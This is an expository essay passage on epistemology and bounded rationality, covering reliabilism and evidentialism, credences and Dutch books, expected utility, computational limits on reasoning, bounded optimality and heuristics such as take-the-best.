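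Reliabilists also have to say which process needs to be reliable. Feldman and Conee give the example of Jones, who looks out one evening and sees a bright disc. It is a luminous frisbee, and he clearly remembers giving his daughter one, but he likes the idea of extraterrestrial visitors and manages to believe that he is seeing a flying saucer. The process that produced his belief could be described as looking, which is generally reliable, or as disregarding what he remembers, which is not. If it is described narrowly enough, it has happened only once and is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Goldman had already raised this problem but had no exact solution. He suggested that a relevant process must accept inputs on any subject, which would exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts. Feldman and Conee think the only satisfactory choice of process is believing on the basis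 of fitting evidence, which would make reliabilism a roundabout version of their own view.

### A network that keeps no record of its evidence

Suppose developers train a neural network to name mushrooms, using a million labelled photographs. Training adjusts the network's weights after each batch but stores none of the photographs. Given a new photograph, the network outputs "death cap". It is right 95% of the time on photographs like those in its tests. Assume for the sake of argument that this output expresses a belief.

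A reliabilist can call the belief justified even though the photographs are lost, just as a belief about tigers can be justified after its source is forgotten. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer, and the network is similar. But the reliabilist still has to choose which process to assess. A network that is right 95 per cent of the time overall might be right 99 per cent of the time on photographs taken in daylight and only 60 per cent of the time on those taken with a flash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers situations linked to the one at hand. The 95 per cent figure measures global reliability, but someone holding a mushroom she has just photographed with a flash needs to know the network's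 local reliability.

An evidentialist has more trouble counting the network's belief as well founded. The network has the photograph, so its position differs somewhat from that of a clairvoyant who has no experience of what he believes in. But Feldman and Conee explain why seeing a thing is evidence for it by pointing to further evidence, such as what other people have taught us. The labels served as that further evidence during training, and the network no longer has them. If the adjusted numbers themselves counted as evidence, so would almost any reliable disposition, including the clairvoyant's, and evidentialism would differ little from reliabilism. The stricter and more natural evidentialist answer is that the network's belief is not well founded.

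If a person who uses the network knows its test results, and her photograph is like those in the test, she has evidence that the mushroom is a death cap. Her belief can then be well founded even if the network's is not. But without a record of its sources, the network cannot correct its beliefs selectively. Suppose one contributor mislabelled 500 of the training photographs. A botanist who remembered her sources could drop the beliefs that came from him and keep the others. The network cannot trace which of its outputs depend on his labels, so its developers would have to train or adjust it again. Reliability may therefore be enough for someone else to trust an agent's beliefs, but an agent that has to correct its own beliefs also needs some record of what they are based on.

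### Degrees of belief

All-or-nothing belief causes a problem for people who know they make mistakes. Godden discusses Gilbert Harman's point that a rational but fallible person should believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, which makes her beliefs inconsistent because they cannot all be true. This is easier to handle with credences. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims, her credence that they are all true should be 0.99^100, or about 0.37. She can be almost sure of each claim and still think she is probably wrong about at least one.

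An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is below 0, a claim that must be true has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. The credences in a claim A and its negation, not-A, must therefore add up to 1. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in both is incoherent, because its credences add up to 1.2.

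One argument against these credences involves betting. If the agent has credence 0.6 that A is true and 0.6 that A is false, it should regard 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the agent pays 1.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets that each seem fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss is called a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the two tickets together cost 1 and pay 1, so the agent breaks even. In general, nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent with coherent credences.

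The agent could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but its credences would still be flawed, because they imply a value of 1.20 for a pair of tickets that is certain to pay 1. A more serious objection is that a sure loss is a practical problem, whereas the argument is supposed to show a fault in the beliefs themselves.

The accuracy argument avoids this objection because it does not mention money. It measures how far the credences are from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, squaring each error and adding up the results. For the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the total if A is true is:

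(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If A is false, the two errors swap and the total is still 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 whether or not A is true. The agent could therefore have been closer to the truth without learning anything about A.

This doesn't depend on the two credences being equal. If an agent has credences of 0.8 in A and 0.5 in not-A, lowering each by 0.15 makes them add up to 1 and reduces its total error by 0.045, whether A is true or false. No change to coherent credences reduces the error in both cases. For example, moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the total error from 0.72 to 0.50 if A is false, but raises it from 0.32 to 0.50 if A is true.

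The argument depends on how one measures error. If we add up the errors without squaring them, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have a total error of 1 whether A is true or false, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Someone who uses the accuracy argument therefore needs a reason to square the errors. One reason is that squared error is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her real credence. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and if she reports 1, it is 0.40. With unsquared errors, she expects an error of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 and only 0.40 if she reports 1, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating.

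### Coherent, calibrated and badly informed

Coherence only concerns how an agent's credences fit together. Someone can coherently have a credence of 0.99 that the Earth is flat and 0.01 that it is not. Her credences should also match the strength of her evidence. This applies the evidentialist's idea of fit to degrees of belief, so suspending judgement about the ducks becomes a credence of 0.5.

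Calibration compares credences with results. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and so on for every other figure she uses. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Ben gives a 50 per cent chance every day without looking outside, and he is calibrated. Carla says 90 per cent on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. On the other 50 days she says 10 per cent, and it rains on 5. She is calibrated too, but her forecasts are far more useful to someone planning a picnic. Average squared error, a proper scoring rule on which lower scores are better, is 0.25 for Ben and 0.09 for Carla.

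Calibration also depends on which forecasts one counts together, much as reliability depends on how one describes a process. If it rains on 80 per cent of winter days and 20 per cent of summer days, with equal numbers of each, Ben's daily forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain is calibrated over the two seasons combined, but far too low in winter and far too high in summer. Similarly, how well calibrated a language model appears depends on which questions researchers choose for the test.

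### Good decisions and bad luck

A good decision can turn out badly. Suppose Dora can bet on a fair coin, gaining 3 on heads and losing 1 on tails, and she can easily afford the loss. Her expected gain is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If she accepts and the coin lands tails, she made a good choice and had bad luck. A man who drives home drunk still chose badly even if he arrives safely, so judging the two decisions by their outcomes would wrongly rank his above hers.

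Decision theory therefore tells agents to maximise expected utility, not the utility they will actually get, which they usually cannot know in advance. Pollock admits that he did not find this obvious when he first came across it as an undergraduate, and he thinks people come to accept it by reflecting on actual examples of deliberation. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the results:

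EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.3. Leaving her umbrella at home has a utility of 10 if the weather stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 8 if the weather stays dry, because she has to carry it, and 7 if it rains. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the expected utility of taking it is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7. She should therefore take the umbrella, although it probably won't rain. If her credence in rain were 0.1, the expected utilities would be 9 for leaving it and 7.9 for taking it, so she should leave it at home.

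In expected utility theory, the choice depends only on the probabilities and subjective values of the outcomes, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. The theory assumes that Ann knows her options and their possible outcomes, has a credence for each outcome, and can compare all the outcomes on one scale. Her preferences must also be consistent. If she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no set of utilities could represent her preferences. The theory also ignores the time and effort the calculation takes, which matters to an agent with little time. And it does not evaluate goals, so a choice can maximise expected utility even if its aim is to poison someone.

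The formula also works with any credences, whether or not they are well grounded. If Ann got her 0.3 from a horoscope, taking the umbrella is the right choice given her credence, but she has no good ground for the credence. Someone can also make the right choice for a bad reason, as Dora would have if she had accepted the bet because heads was her lucky side. A well-grounded decision therefore requires that the agent's credences are well grounded and that the agent makes the choice because of them.

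Good consequences can be a reason to act, but they are not evidence that a belief is true. Feldman and Conee discuss John Heil's example of Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband Burt is seeing another woman. If she believed it, she would behave in ways that led to a divorce, and she would be better off if the marriage survived. Feldman and Conee conclude that it would be prudent for Sally not to believe that Burt is unfaithful, even though her evidence supports believing it.

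## What does rationality require of an agent with limited time and memory?

Ann could work out whether to take her umbrella because she had only two options and two kinds of weather to consider. Most choices involve more options and more possible circumstances, and the amount of calculation grows much faster than the size of the problem. An agent, whether a person or a supercomputer, would never finish if it tried to do everything that logic, probability theory and decision theory require.

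### Why no agent can meet the ideal

Using a truth table to check whether an agent's beliefs are consistent can take far more time than the agent has. The table has a row for every combination of true and false among the simple sentences that make up the beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Two simple sentences need four rows, and each further sentence doubles the number, so 140 logically independent sentences need 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which takes the example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, estimates that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. That estimate assumes the machine checks about 2 × 10^24 rows a second.

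Comparing beliefs two at a time would be easy, since 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs, but it would miss some inconsistencies. For example, any two of the statements "Ann is in Paris or Rome", "Ann is not in Paris" and "Ann is not in Rome" can be true together, but all three cannot.

Programs can often determine whether a set of sentences is consistent without checking the whole truth table. But the general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every case would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found a fast method. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.) Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

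Reasoning with probabilities is no easier. A complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient has 2^30 entries, more than a billion. A belief network is more manageable because it records only which facts depend directly on which others. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz points out that exact inference is still intractable in the worst case for networks where more than one path connects two facts, and that medicine often needs such networks.

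*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that even a choice between two actions can be intractable. For example, a regulator must approve or reject a drug after a safety trial. She knows exactly how the trial produces its results, but she has not been given the probability of each result if the drug is safe and if it is dangerous, which she needs to apply Bayes' rule. Under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, Liu proves that no fast method picks the best action in every problem of this kind, unless one action is best whatever the truth is.

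Accepting a slightly worse choice helps less than one might expect. Suppose approving a drug has a utility of 10 if it is safe and 1 if it is dangerous, while rejecting it has a utility of 6 if it is safe and 8 if it is dangerous. A regulator who always rejects gets at least 60 per cent of the best expected utility available without reading any trial results. Liu shows that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method that works for every trial can guarantee her even slightly more than 60 per cent after every possible result. She can do better if she accepts occasional failures and the trial has a limited number of possible results, because she can then simulate the trial many times and count the outcomes.

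These are all worst-case results, so a simple method might still work on most of the problems an agent actually faces. But they count against the ideal norms, because those norms apply to hard problems too.

AIXI, the mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, ignores the time and memory that computation takes. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, giving a program of length ℓ a prior weight of 2^−ℓ so that simpler environments count for more. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that predicting even an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation, and that real agents save effort by doing such work once and reusing the results. If computation took no time or memory, an agent would gain nothing by keeping those results.

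### Can a norm be binding if nobody can follow it?

Pollock thinks rationality cannot require people to do what they are unable to do. On his account, the norms of human rationality describe what people know how to do, so they cannot include a norm that people could not follow. This rules out the instruction to consider every possible action and choose one that maximises expected utility, because there are always infinitely many possible actions. It also rules out the demand that a rational agent believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Pollock suggests instead that the agent should update its beliefs when it discovers a new consequence of them.

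Cherniak (1983) also argues for a minimal conception of rationality instead of an ideal one, starting from the structure of human memory. He complains that nearly all philosophers have idealised the agent's memory, including W. V. Quine in his influential model of how a person's beliefs fit together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests it may hold as few as four. People can therefore compare only a handful of their beliefs at a time, and two conflicting beliefs may never come to mind together. Under Cherniak's minimal standard, a rational agent must draw some of the useful conclusions from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies, but it needn't do either completely.

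Other philosophers keep the ideal and ask real agents to approximate it. They compare it to a physicist's frictionless model, which shows how force, mass and acceleration are related even though no real slope is frictionless. On this view, an adult who checks many of her beliefs against one another is more rational than a small child who checks few, though neither could check them all. Critics reply that physicists later add friction, whereas philosophers often treat their idealised results as final. They also doubt that an ideal agent would reason at all, since it would already have every conclusion available.

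The betting argument for coherence supports the idea that an agent benefits from becoming more coherent, even if it remains incoherent. If it lowers its credences in a claim and its negation from 0.6 each to 0.55 each, the sure loss it risks falls from 0.20 to 0.10. But removing inconsistencies is not always an improvement, because an agent could remove them all by giving up all its beliefs, and it would be worse off.

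Tying the norm to the agent's abilities also has an uncomfortable consequence. If experiments showed that people could not check even twelve beliefs for consistency, perhaps rationality would not require them to. By the same reasoning, an agent could escape a requirement of rationality by losing some of its memory. It seems right not to blame such an agent, but wrong to say that it reasons as well as before. An ideal that ignores the agent's limits lets us say that its reasoning has become worse.

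Pollock leaves room for this, since he thinks many traditional theories describe an "ideal target", the conclusions an agent should reach if it could do all the relevant thinking. The two sides can therefore agree on the ideal as a measure and disagree only about whether falling short of it is irrational. Pollock and Cherniak seem right that it need not be. A teacher can mark an exam out of 100 without thinking a pupil who scores 95 has done anything wrong. But the pupil can't learn from the marking scheme how to divide her three hours between the questions, and limited agents need that kind of advice.

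### Good enough decisions

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, proposed that agents satisfice, which means they set an aspiration level, consider options one at a time, and stop at the first one that meets it. Suppose Ed is looking for a flat. Flats are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, and he subtracts 2 points for the effort of each viewing. If he holds out for a quality of at least 80, one flat in five qualifies, so he expects to view five. The flat he takes will have a quality of 90 on average, and subtracting 10 points for the viewings leaves 80. If he holds out for 95, he expects 20 viewings and a net score of only 57.5. If he settles for 50, he expects a net score of 71.

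An aspiration level of 80 is the best one for Ed, but he could calculate it only because he knew how good flats tend to be and what a viewing costs. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian grant that people have calculated the best level for certain problems, but they object that this work allows only the level to vary, not the rest of the agent's design. Ed might do better still by reading the advertisements first, but changing his aspiration level would not add that step to his search.

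Simon's broader idea of bounded rationality (rationality for agents with limited information, time and computation) still has supporters. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes it as a test of whether AI agents behave correctly. An agent would pass if it made reasonable decisions given what it knew and could do. Its job would include managing its own limits, for example by choosing how much money to spend on a decision and when to ask a human supervisor. This test is sensible, but it doesn't specify what makes a decision reasonable.

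The statistician I. J. Good gave a more exact answer by distinguishing ordinary maximising, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose Ann has to choose between two phone contracts that differ in price by at most £10, and it would take her an hour to find out which is cheaper. If she would pay more than £10 to have that hour free, type II rationality requires her to pick one without comparing them.

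### Perfect players and possible programs

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that people might mean by "rationality" in an agent, the first of which is perfect rationality. A perfectly rational chess player would maximise its expected points with every move, given everything it had perceived, including the clock. They claim that no program could play this way, because choosing a move requires computation, which takes time.

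Calculative rationality is easier to achieve but not very useful. An agent with this property eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A programmer can write a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and then makes the best move, but the search may take 10^50 times too long, and the program will lose on time before it moves. An agent can therefore follow a nearly ideal procedure and still get terrible results.

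Metalevel rationality is Russell and Subramanian's interpretation of Good's type II rationality. In chess, each basic computation looks one move further along some line of play and updates the estimate of which move is best. A metalevel rational player carries out whichever series of these computations leads it to the best move within the time limit. But it first has to find that series, which also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Programmers use rough rules to limit how far a chess program looks ahead, and these help but are not guaranteed to be the best ones.

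Russell and Subramanian favour the last property, bounded optimality, which belongs to an agent that runs the best program its machine can run. They define such a program as follows:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), where l ranges over L_M

M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs that can run on it, and **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the probability-weighted average utility of running program l on the machine in those environments, and "argmax" picks out the program with the highest average. The definition of perfect rationality has the same form, but it maximises over every possible way of responding to what the agent perceives, including ways that no program could carry out in time.

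At least one bounded-optimal program must exist for any machine with finite memory. Russell and Subramanian imagine a computer with 8 megabytes, which is 2^26 bits. It can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but one or more of them must have the best expected score under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

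### A program for sorting post

Russell and Subramanian did find bounded-optimal programs for a much simpler task, in which a machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine can run several neural networks in turn, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best reading it has so far or reject the letter.

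Suppose one network takes 1 second and reads half of all codes correctly, and another takes 5 seconds and reads 90 per cent correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correct reading is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. The quick network finishes in time on 90 per cent of occasions, so by itself it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The slow one finishes in time on 50 per cent of occasions and scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the machine runs the quick network first and then the slow one, it has only the quick reading if the next letter arrives between 1 and 6 seconds, and it has the slow one after that:

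0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61

The machine scores much better without any extra hardware, but this depends on its not knowing when the next letter will come. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the machine knew, it should run only the most accurate network that would finish in time.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 networks whose running times went up to 40 seconds. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence performed about 7 per cent better. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. They assumed a formula for how accuracy rises with running time, so the 7 per cent illustrates the method and does not measure what a real sorter would gain.

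### Deciding how to decide

Good's proposal leads to a regress. Ann should compare her phone contracts only if the expected saving is worth an hour of her time. But estimating the saving might take ten minutes, so she should first decide whether the estimate is worth ten minutes, and that decision takes time too. If she must justify each stage of thinking before she begins it, she can never start thinking.

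Russell and Subramanian avoid this by optimising the program instead of each decision. The mail sorter runs its networks in a fixed order, without considering whether to run the slow one. This is rational because no other program would do better over all the letters it is likely to receive, although another order may well have been better for a particular letter. They find a similar idea in Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

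The designer has to decide how long to spend looking for a good program, so one might object that the regress has only moved from the agent to its designer. But the designer searches only once, and the agent benefits with every letter. With 40 networks there are about a trillion sequences worth considering, but Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds the best long sequences out of shorter ones and needs only on the order of a million steps. More importantly, a program can be bounded-optimal even if nobody has worked out that it is, just as a cyclist can ride well without ever having justified how she does it. Such a program could have come from training, evolution or luck.

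### What the best program depends on

The reply works only if the program has to handle a range of problems. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe an agent that sees a number below 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and has to say whether it is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. If it could choose a different program for each number, the best program for a prime would say "prime" without doing any arithmetic, and the best program for any other number would say "not prime" in the same way. A realistic version of the problem therefore has to specify which numbers the agent might see and how likely each one is.

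That specification makes a large difference. Fewer than 4 per cent of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so if each is equally likely, a program that always says "not prime" earns about $925 on average. If half the numbers it is given are prime, the same program earns nothing on average, and one that tests for small factors does better. Bounded optimality is always relative to an assumed environment, so a program that is optimal for that environment may perform badly if the assumption is wrong.

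Russell and Subramanian's first results assume that the designer knows how accurate each network is, how long it takes and how the arrival times vary. They then show that a designer can learn some of this from experience. If each learned network is within 0.02 of the best possible and each estimate of its accuracy is within 0.01 of the truth, the program falls short of the best by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. But this result assumes that the environment stays the same. They consider that assumption too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later.

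The assumption about deadlines can be dropped. A universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. Suppose a specialised program needs t seconds. The first stage at least t seconds long takes less than 2t seconds, and all the earlier stages together also take less than 2t seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore does at least as well as the specialised one, whatever the deadline. This does not help if the mail changes, for example if the machine is moved to a country with different postcodes.

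Bounded optimality also does not settle whether a particular belief is justified. Suppose a small robot guards a warehouse. Its memory has room for only two beliefs about a noise, "burglar" and "nothing there", and missing a burglar is far worse than raising a false alarm. The best program for it may be one that makes it believe "burglar" whenever it hears anything. One night it hears a miaow and believes that there is a burglar. An evidentialist would not call this belief justified, because it goes against the evidence, and neither would a reliabilist, because the process that produced it is nearly always wrong. Conversely, a robot that spends an hour counting the bricks in the wall while burglars empty the warehouse uses its time badly, but its belief about the number of bricks is well grounded.

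Someone might reply that the first robot only acts as if there were a burglar. An agent with more memory would keep its credences separate from its actions, as Ann does when she takes an umbrella on a day that will probably be dry. Russell and Subramanian would have no objection, since for them an agent's actions matter first, not whether it thinks at all. But this makes bounded optimality a standard of practical rationality, and an agent's beliefs need a separate standard. Pollock's generic rationality is also a practical standard, because he judges the belief-forming parts of an agent by what they contribute to its practical success.

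### Departing from a default

Finding a bounded-optimal program is usually too hard, so some researchers use a simpler model, in which thinking moves an agent away from what it would have done by default. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, set out an early version. The agent has a default policy, p0, which gives the probability of each action if the agent doesn't think at all. It then chooses a new policy, p, that maximises expected utility minus a cost for departing from the default:

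Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p0(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the agent follows its default policy and grows as its policy differs more from the default. The number β represents the agent's resources. When β is small, 1/β is large, so changes from the default are penalized heavily.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. This means that U(a) − (1/β) ln(p(a)/p0(a)) must be the same for every action, and rearranging gives:

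p(a) ∝ p0(a) · exp(βU(a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0. The table gives the probability that the agent takes the better one, first with an even default and then with a default that favours the worse action by nine to one.

| β | Even default | Default of 0.10 for the better action |
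|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

With an even default and β = 1, always taking the better action would bring a utility of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, leaving 0.31. Tossing a coin has no penalty and leaves 0.50. The policy in the table leaves 0.62, the most this agent can get. As β grows, the agent approaches the perfect maximiser of decision theory. At β = 0 it follows its default, and *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) calls it a creature of habit. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) interprets the policies in between as steps in a process of deliberation, so as an agent with β = 3 deliberates, its probability of choosing the better action would rise from 0.50 through 0.73 to 0.95.

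*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) limits the divergence instead of penalizing it. If the default gives every action equal probability, always choosing the better of two actions takes one bit of information, and always choosing the best of 1,024 takes ten. An agent limited to five bits could choose perfectly in the first case but not in the second.

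The model suggests another way out of the regress. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes an agent that samples options at random and stops when its resources run out, so it never has to work out how long to search. For example, an agent with β = 1 could draw an action from its default distribution, always accept the better action, accept the worse one 37 per cent of the time, and otherwise draw again. It would choose the better action 73 per cent of the time. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) notes that an agent whose planning is cut short looks to an outside observer as if it were weighing utility against the amount of information it has to process.

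The model's main weakness is that divergence from a default is not the same as time or memory. Suppose an agent has to say whether a number is prime, and by default it is equally likely to give either answer. Always answering correctly diverges from that default by one bit, whether the number has 2 digits or 200. The two cases need very different amounts of computation, but the model can represent this only if someone chooses a different β for each. The model is therefore better at describing how a limited agent behaves than at predicting which problems the agent will find hard.

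### Charging for computation or limiting memory

Halpern and colleagues represent computation more directly. In one of their two approaches, the agent chooses a program, and running it can reduce the agent's payoff. In a version of the prime number game with smaller stakes, a right answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and running a program for more than 2^20 steps subtracts 10. A program that is always right but always exceeds that limit therefore earns 0, so the agent would do better to pass.

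An agent that chooses this way has to be uncertain about mathematics, since it doesn't know in advance what a program will output. But a coherent agent must give every mathematical truth a credence of 1, because such truths are necessary. Halpern and colleagues allow for the uncertainty by assigning probabilities to impossible states, such as one in which 91 (7 × 13) is prime. A limited agent can then be uncertain about arithmetic without being confused about anything else.

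Accounting for the resources that computation uses also explains why people pay for information that the standard theory treats as worthless. Suppose a secret number is locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. An agent that learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret number, so the standard theory gives those digits no value. But at one attempt per second, the agent would need almost 35,000 years to try every combination, and only 12 days if it already knew the first 20 digits.

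The other approach limits the agent's memory instead of penalizing computation. It models the agent as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as signals arrive. Halpern and colleagues describe a world that is good or bad and switches on average once every 1,000 rounds. A risky action gains 1 when the world is good and loses 1 when it is bad, while a safe action always yields 0. The agent gets signals about the world only when it takes the risky action. An agent that always knew whether the world was good or bad would average 0.5 per round, since the world is good half the time. An automaton with five states, which ignores all but the strongest good and bad signals, averages more than 0.4. One with two states averages more than 0.15, while an agent that acts at random averages 0.

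The two approaches are closely related, because a suitable penalty for each state can lead an agent to choose an automaton of a given size. Researchers have used both to explain some human biases as sensible ways to save limited resources.

Limits on memory can even leave agents better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, they know they will defect in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that if the players are finite automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

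## When is a bias a fault in reasoning?

The five-state automaton that Halpern and colleagues describe ignores weak signals. Bayes' rule requires an agent to take account of them, so by that norm the automaton is biased. But it would be odd to say it reasons badly when it does so well with so little memory.

A bias is a systematic departure of judgements from a stated norm. Suppose Gita guesses the weights of parcels. She is biased relative to the true weights if her guesses are 200 grams too heavy on average, but merely inaccurate if her errors cancel out over many parcels. A judgement can violate one norm and do well by another. A forecaster whose credences in rain and in no rain always add up to 0.95 breaks the probability axioms, but she may still be much closer to the truth than Ben, who coherently gives each a credence of 0.5 every day. We can therefore find a bias by measurement, but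 we need a further argument to show that the reasoner did anything wrong.

### Anchoring and the conjunction fallacy

In a well-known experiment on human bias, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. We can tell that something went wrong without knowing the right answer, because a number from a wheel of fortune is no evidence about the United Nations and should not have affected the estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial number, the anchor, and adjust away from it, but usually not far enough.

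In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one version of the study, 85 per cent of people chose the second option. This is the conjunction fallacy, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as rating "A and B" as more probable than its components. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 20 can be feminist bank tellers.

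Tversky and Kahneman attributed such errors to heuristics, shortcuts that use less information or computation than a full solution. In Linda's case, people seem to judge how well each statement fits the description of her, which is easier than judging how probable it is. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

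A popular alternative divides the mind into a fast, intuitive system that makes errors and a slow, deliberate one that is more rational. According to another article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this division is unsatisfying because rational models work best for vision and movement control, which are fast and involve no deliberation.

### Why a simple rule can predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks heuristics can predict better than a full calculation in the right environment, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat them as second-rate substitutes for one. Take-the-best, a heuristic he has studied, compares two options one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and chooses between them on the first cue where they differ. For example, someone judging which of two cities is larger might check whether one of them is a capital and, if so, choose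 it without considering anything else. Gigerenzer calls a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it.

A statistical example shows how ignoring information can help. Suppose Fay wants to know how long the drive to her new job takes on average. The true average is 28 minutes, and individual journeys have a standard deviation of 6 minutes. She could time four journeys and take the mean, or go by her satnav, which always shows 30 minutes. The mean of four journeys is correct on average, but it can easily be several minutes out, and its expected squared error is 6² ÷ 4 = 9. The satnav is always 2 minutes out, so its squared error is 4, and Fay would do better to ignore her own measurements.

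For any method that learns from a sample, statisticians divide the error like this:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias in this statistical sense is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that no method could predict, such as the effect of traffic on a particular morning, and it is zero here because Fay only wants the average. Her mean has no bias and a variance of 9, while the satnav has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. If she times 36 journeys, the variance of her mean falls to 1, which is less than the satnav's squared bias, so she should trust her own figures.

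Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight and chooses the weights that best fit the data. The more weights it has to choose, the more they can be affected by chance patterns in a small sample. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared regression with take-the-best on 20 real problems, such as predicting which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. On the data used to fit the methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new data, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best to 71 per cent. On average, take-the-best used 2.4 cues and regression used all 7.7 available.

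Three percentage points is a small advantage, and with more data, regression would often catch up, as Fay's mean did. The result also doesn't show that people use take-the-best only where it works. But it refutes the assumption that a method that uses more information must predict better.

The argument doesn't work for the Linda problem, because no environment contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Gigerenzer instead argues that people reasonably take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case the experimenters are applying the wrong norm.

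### Charging for thought

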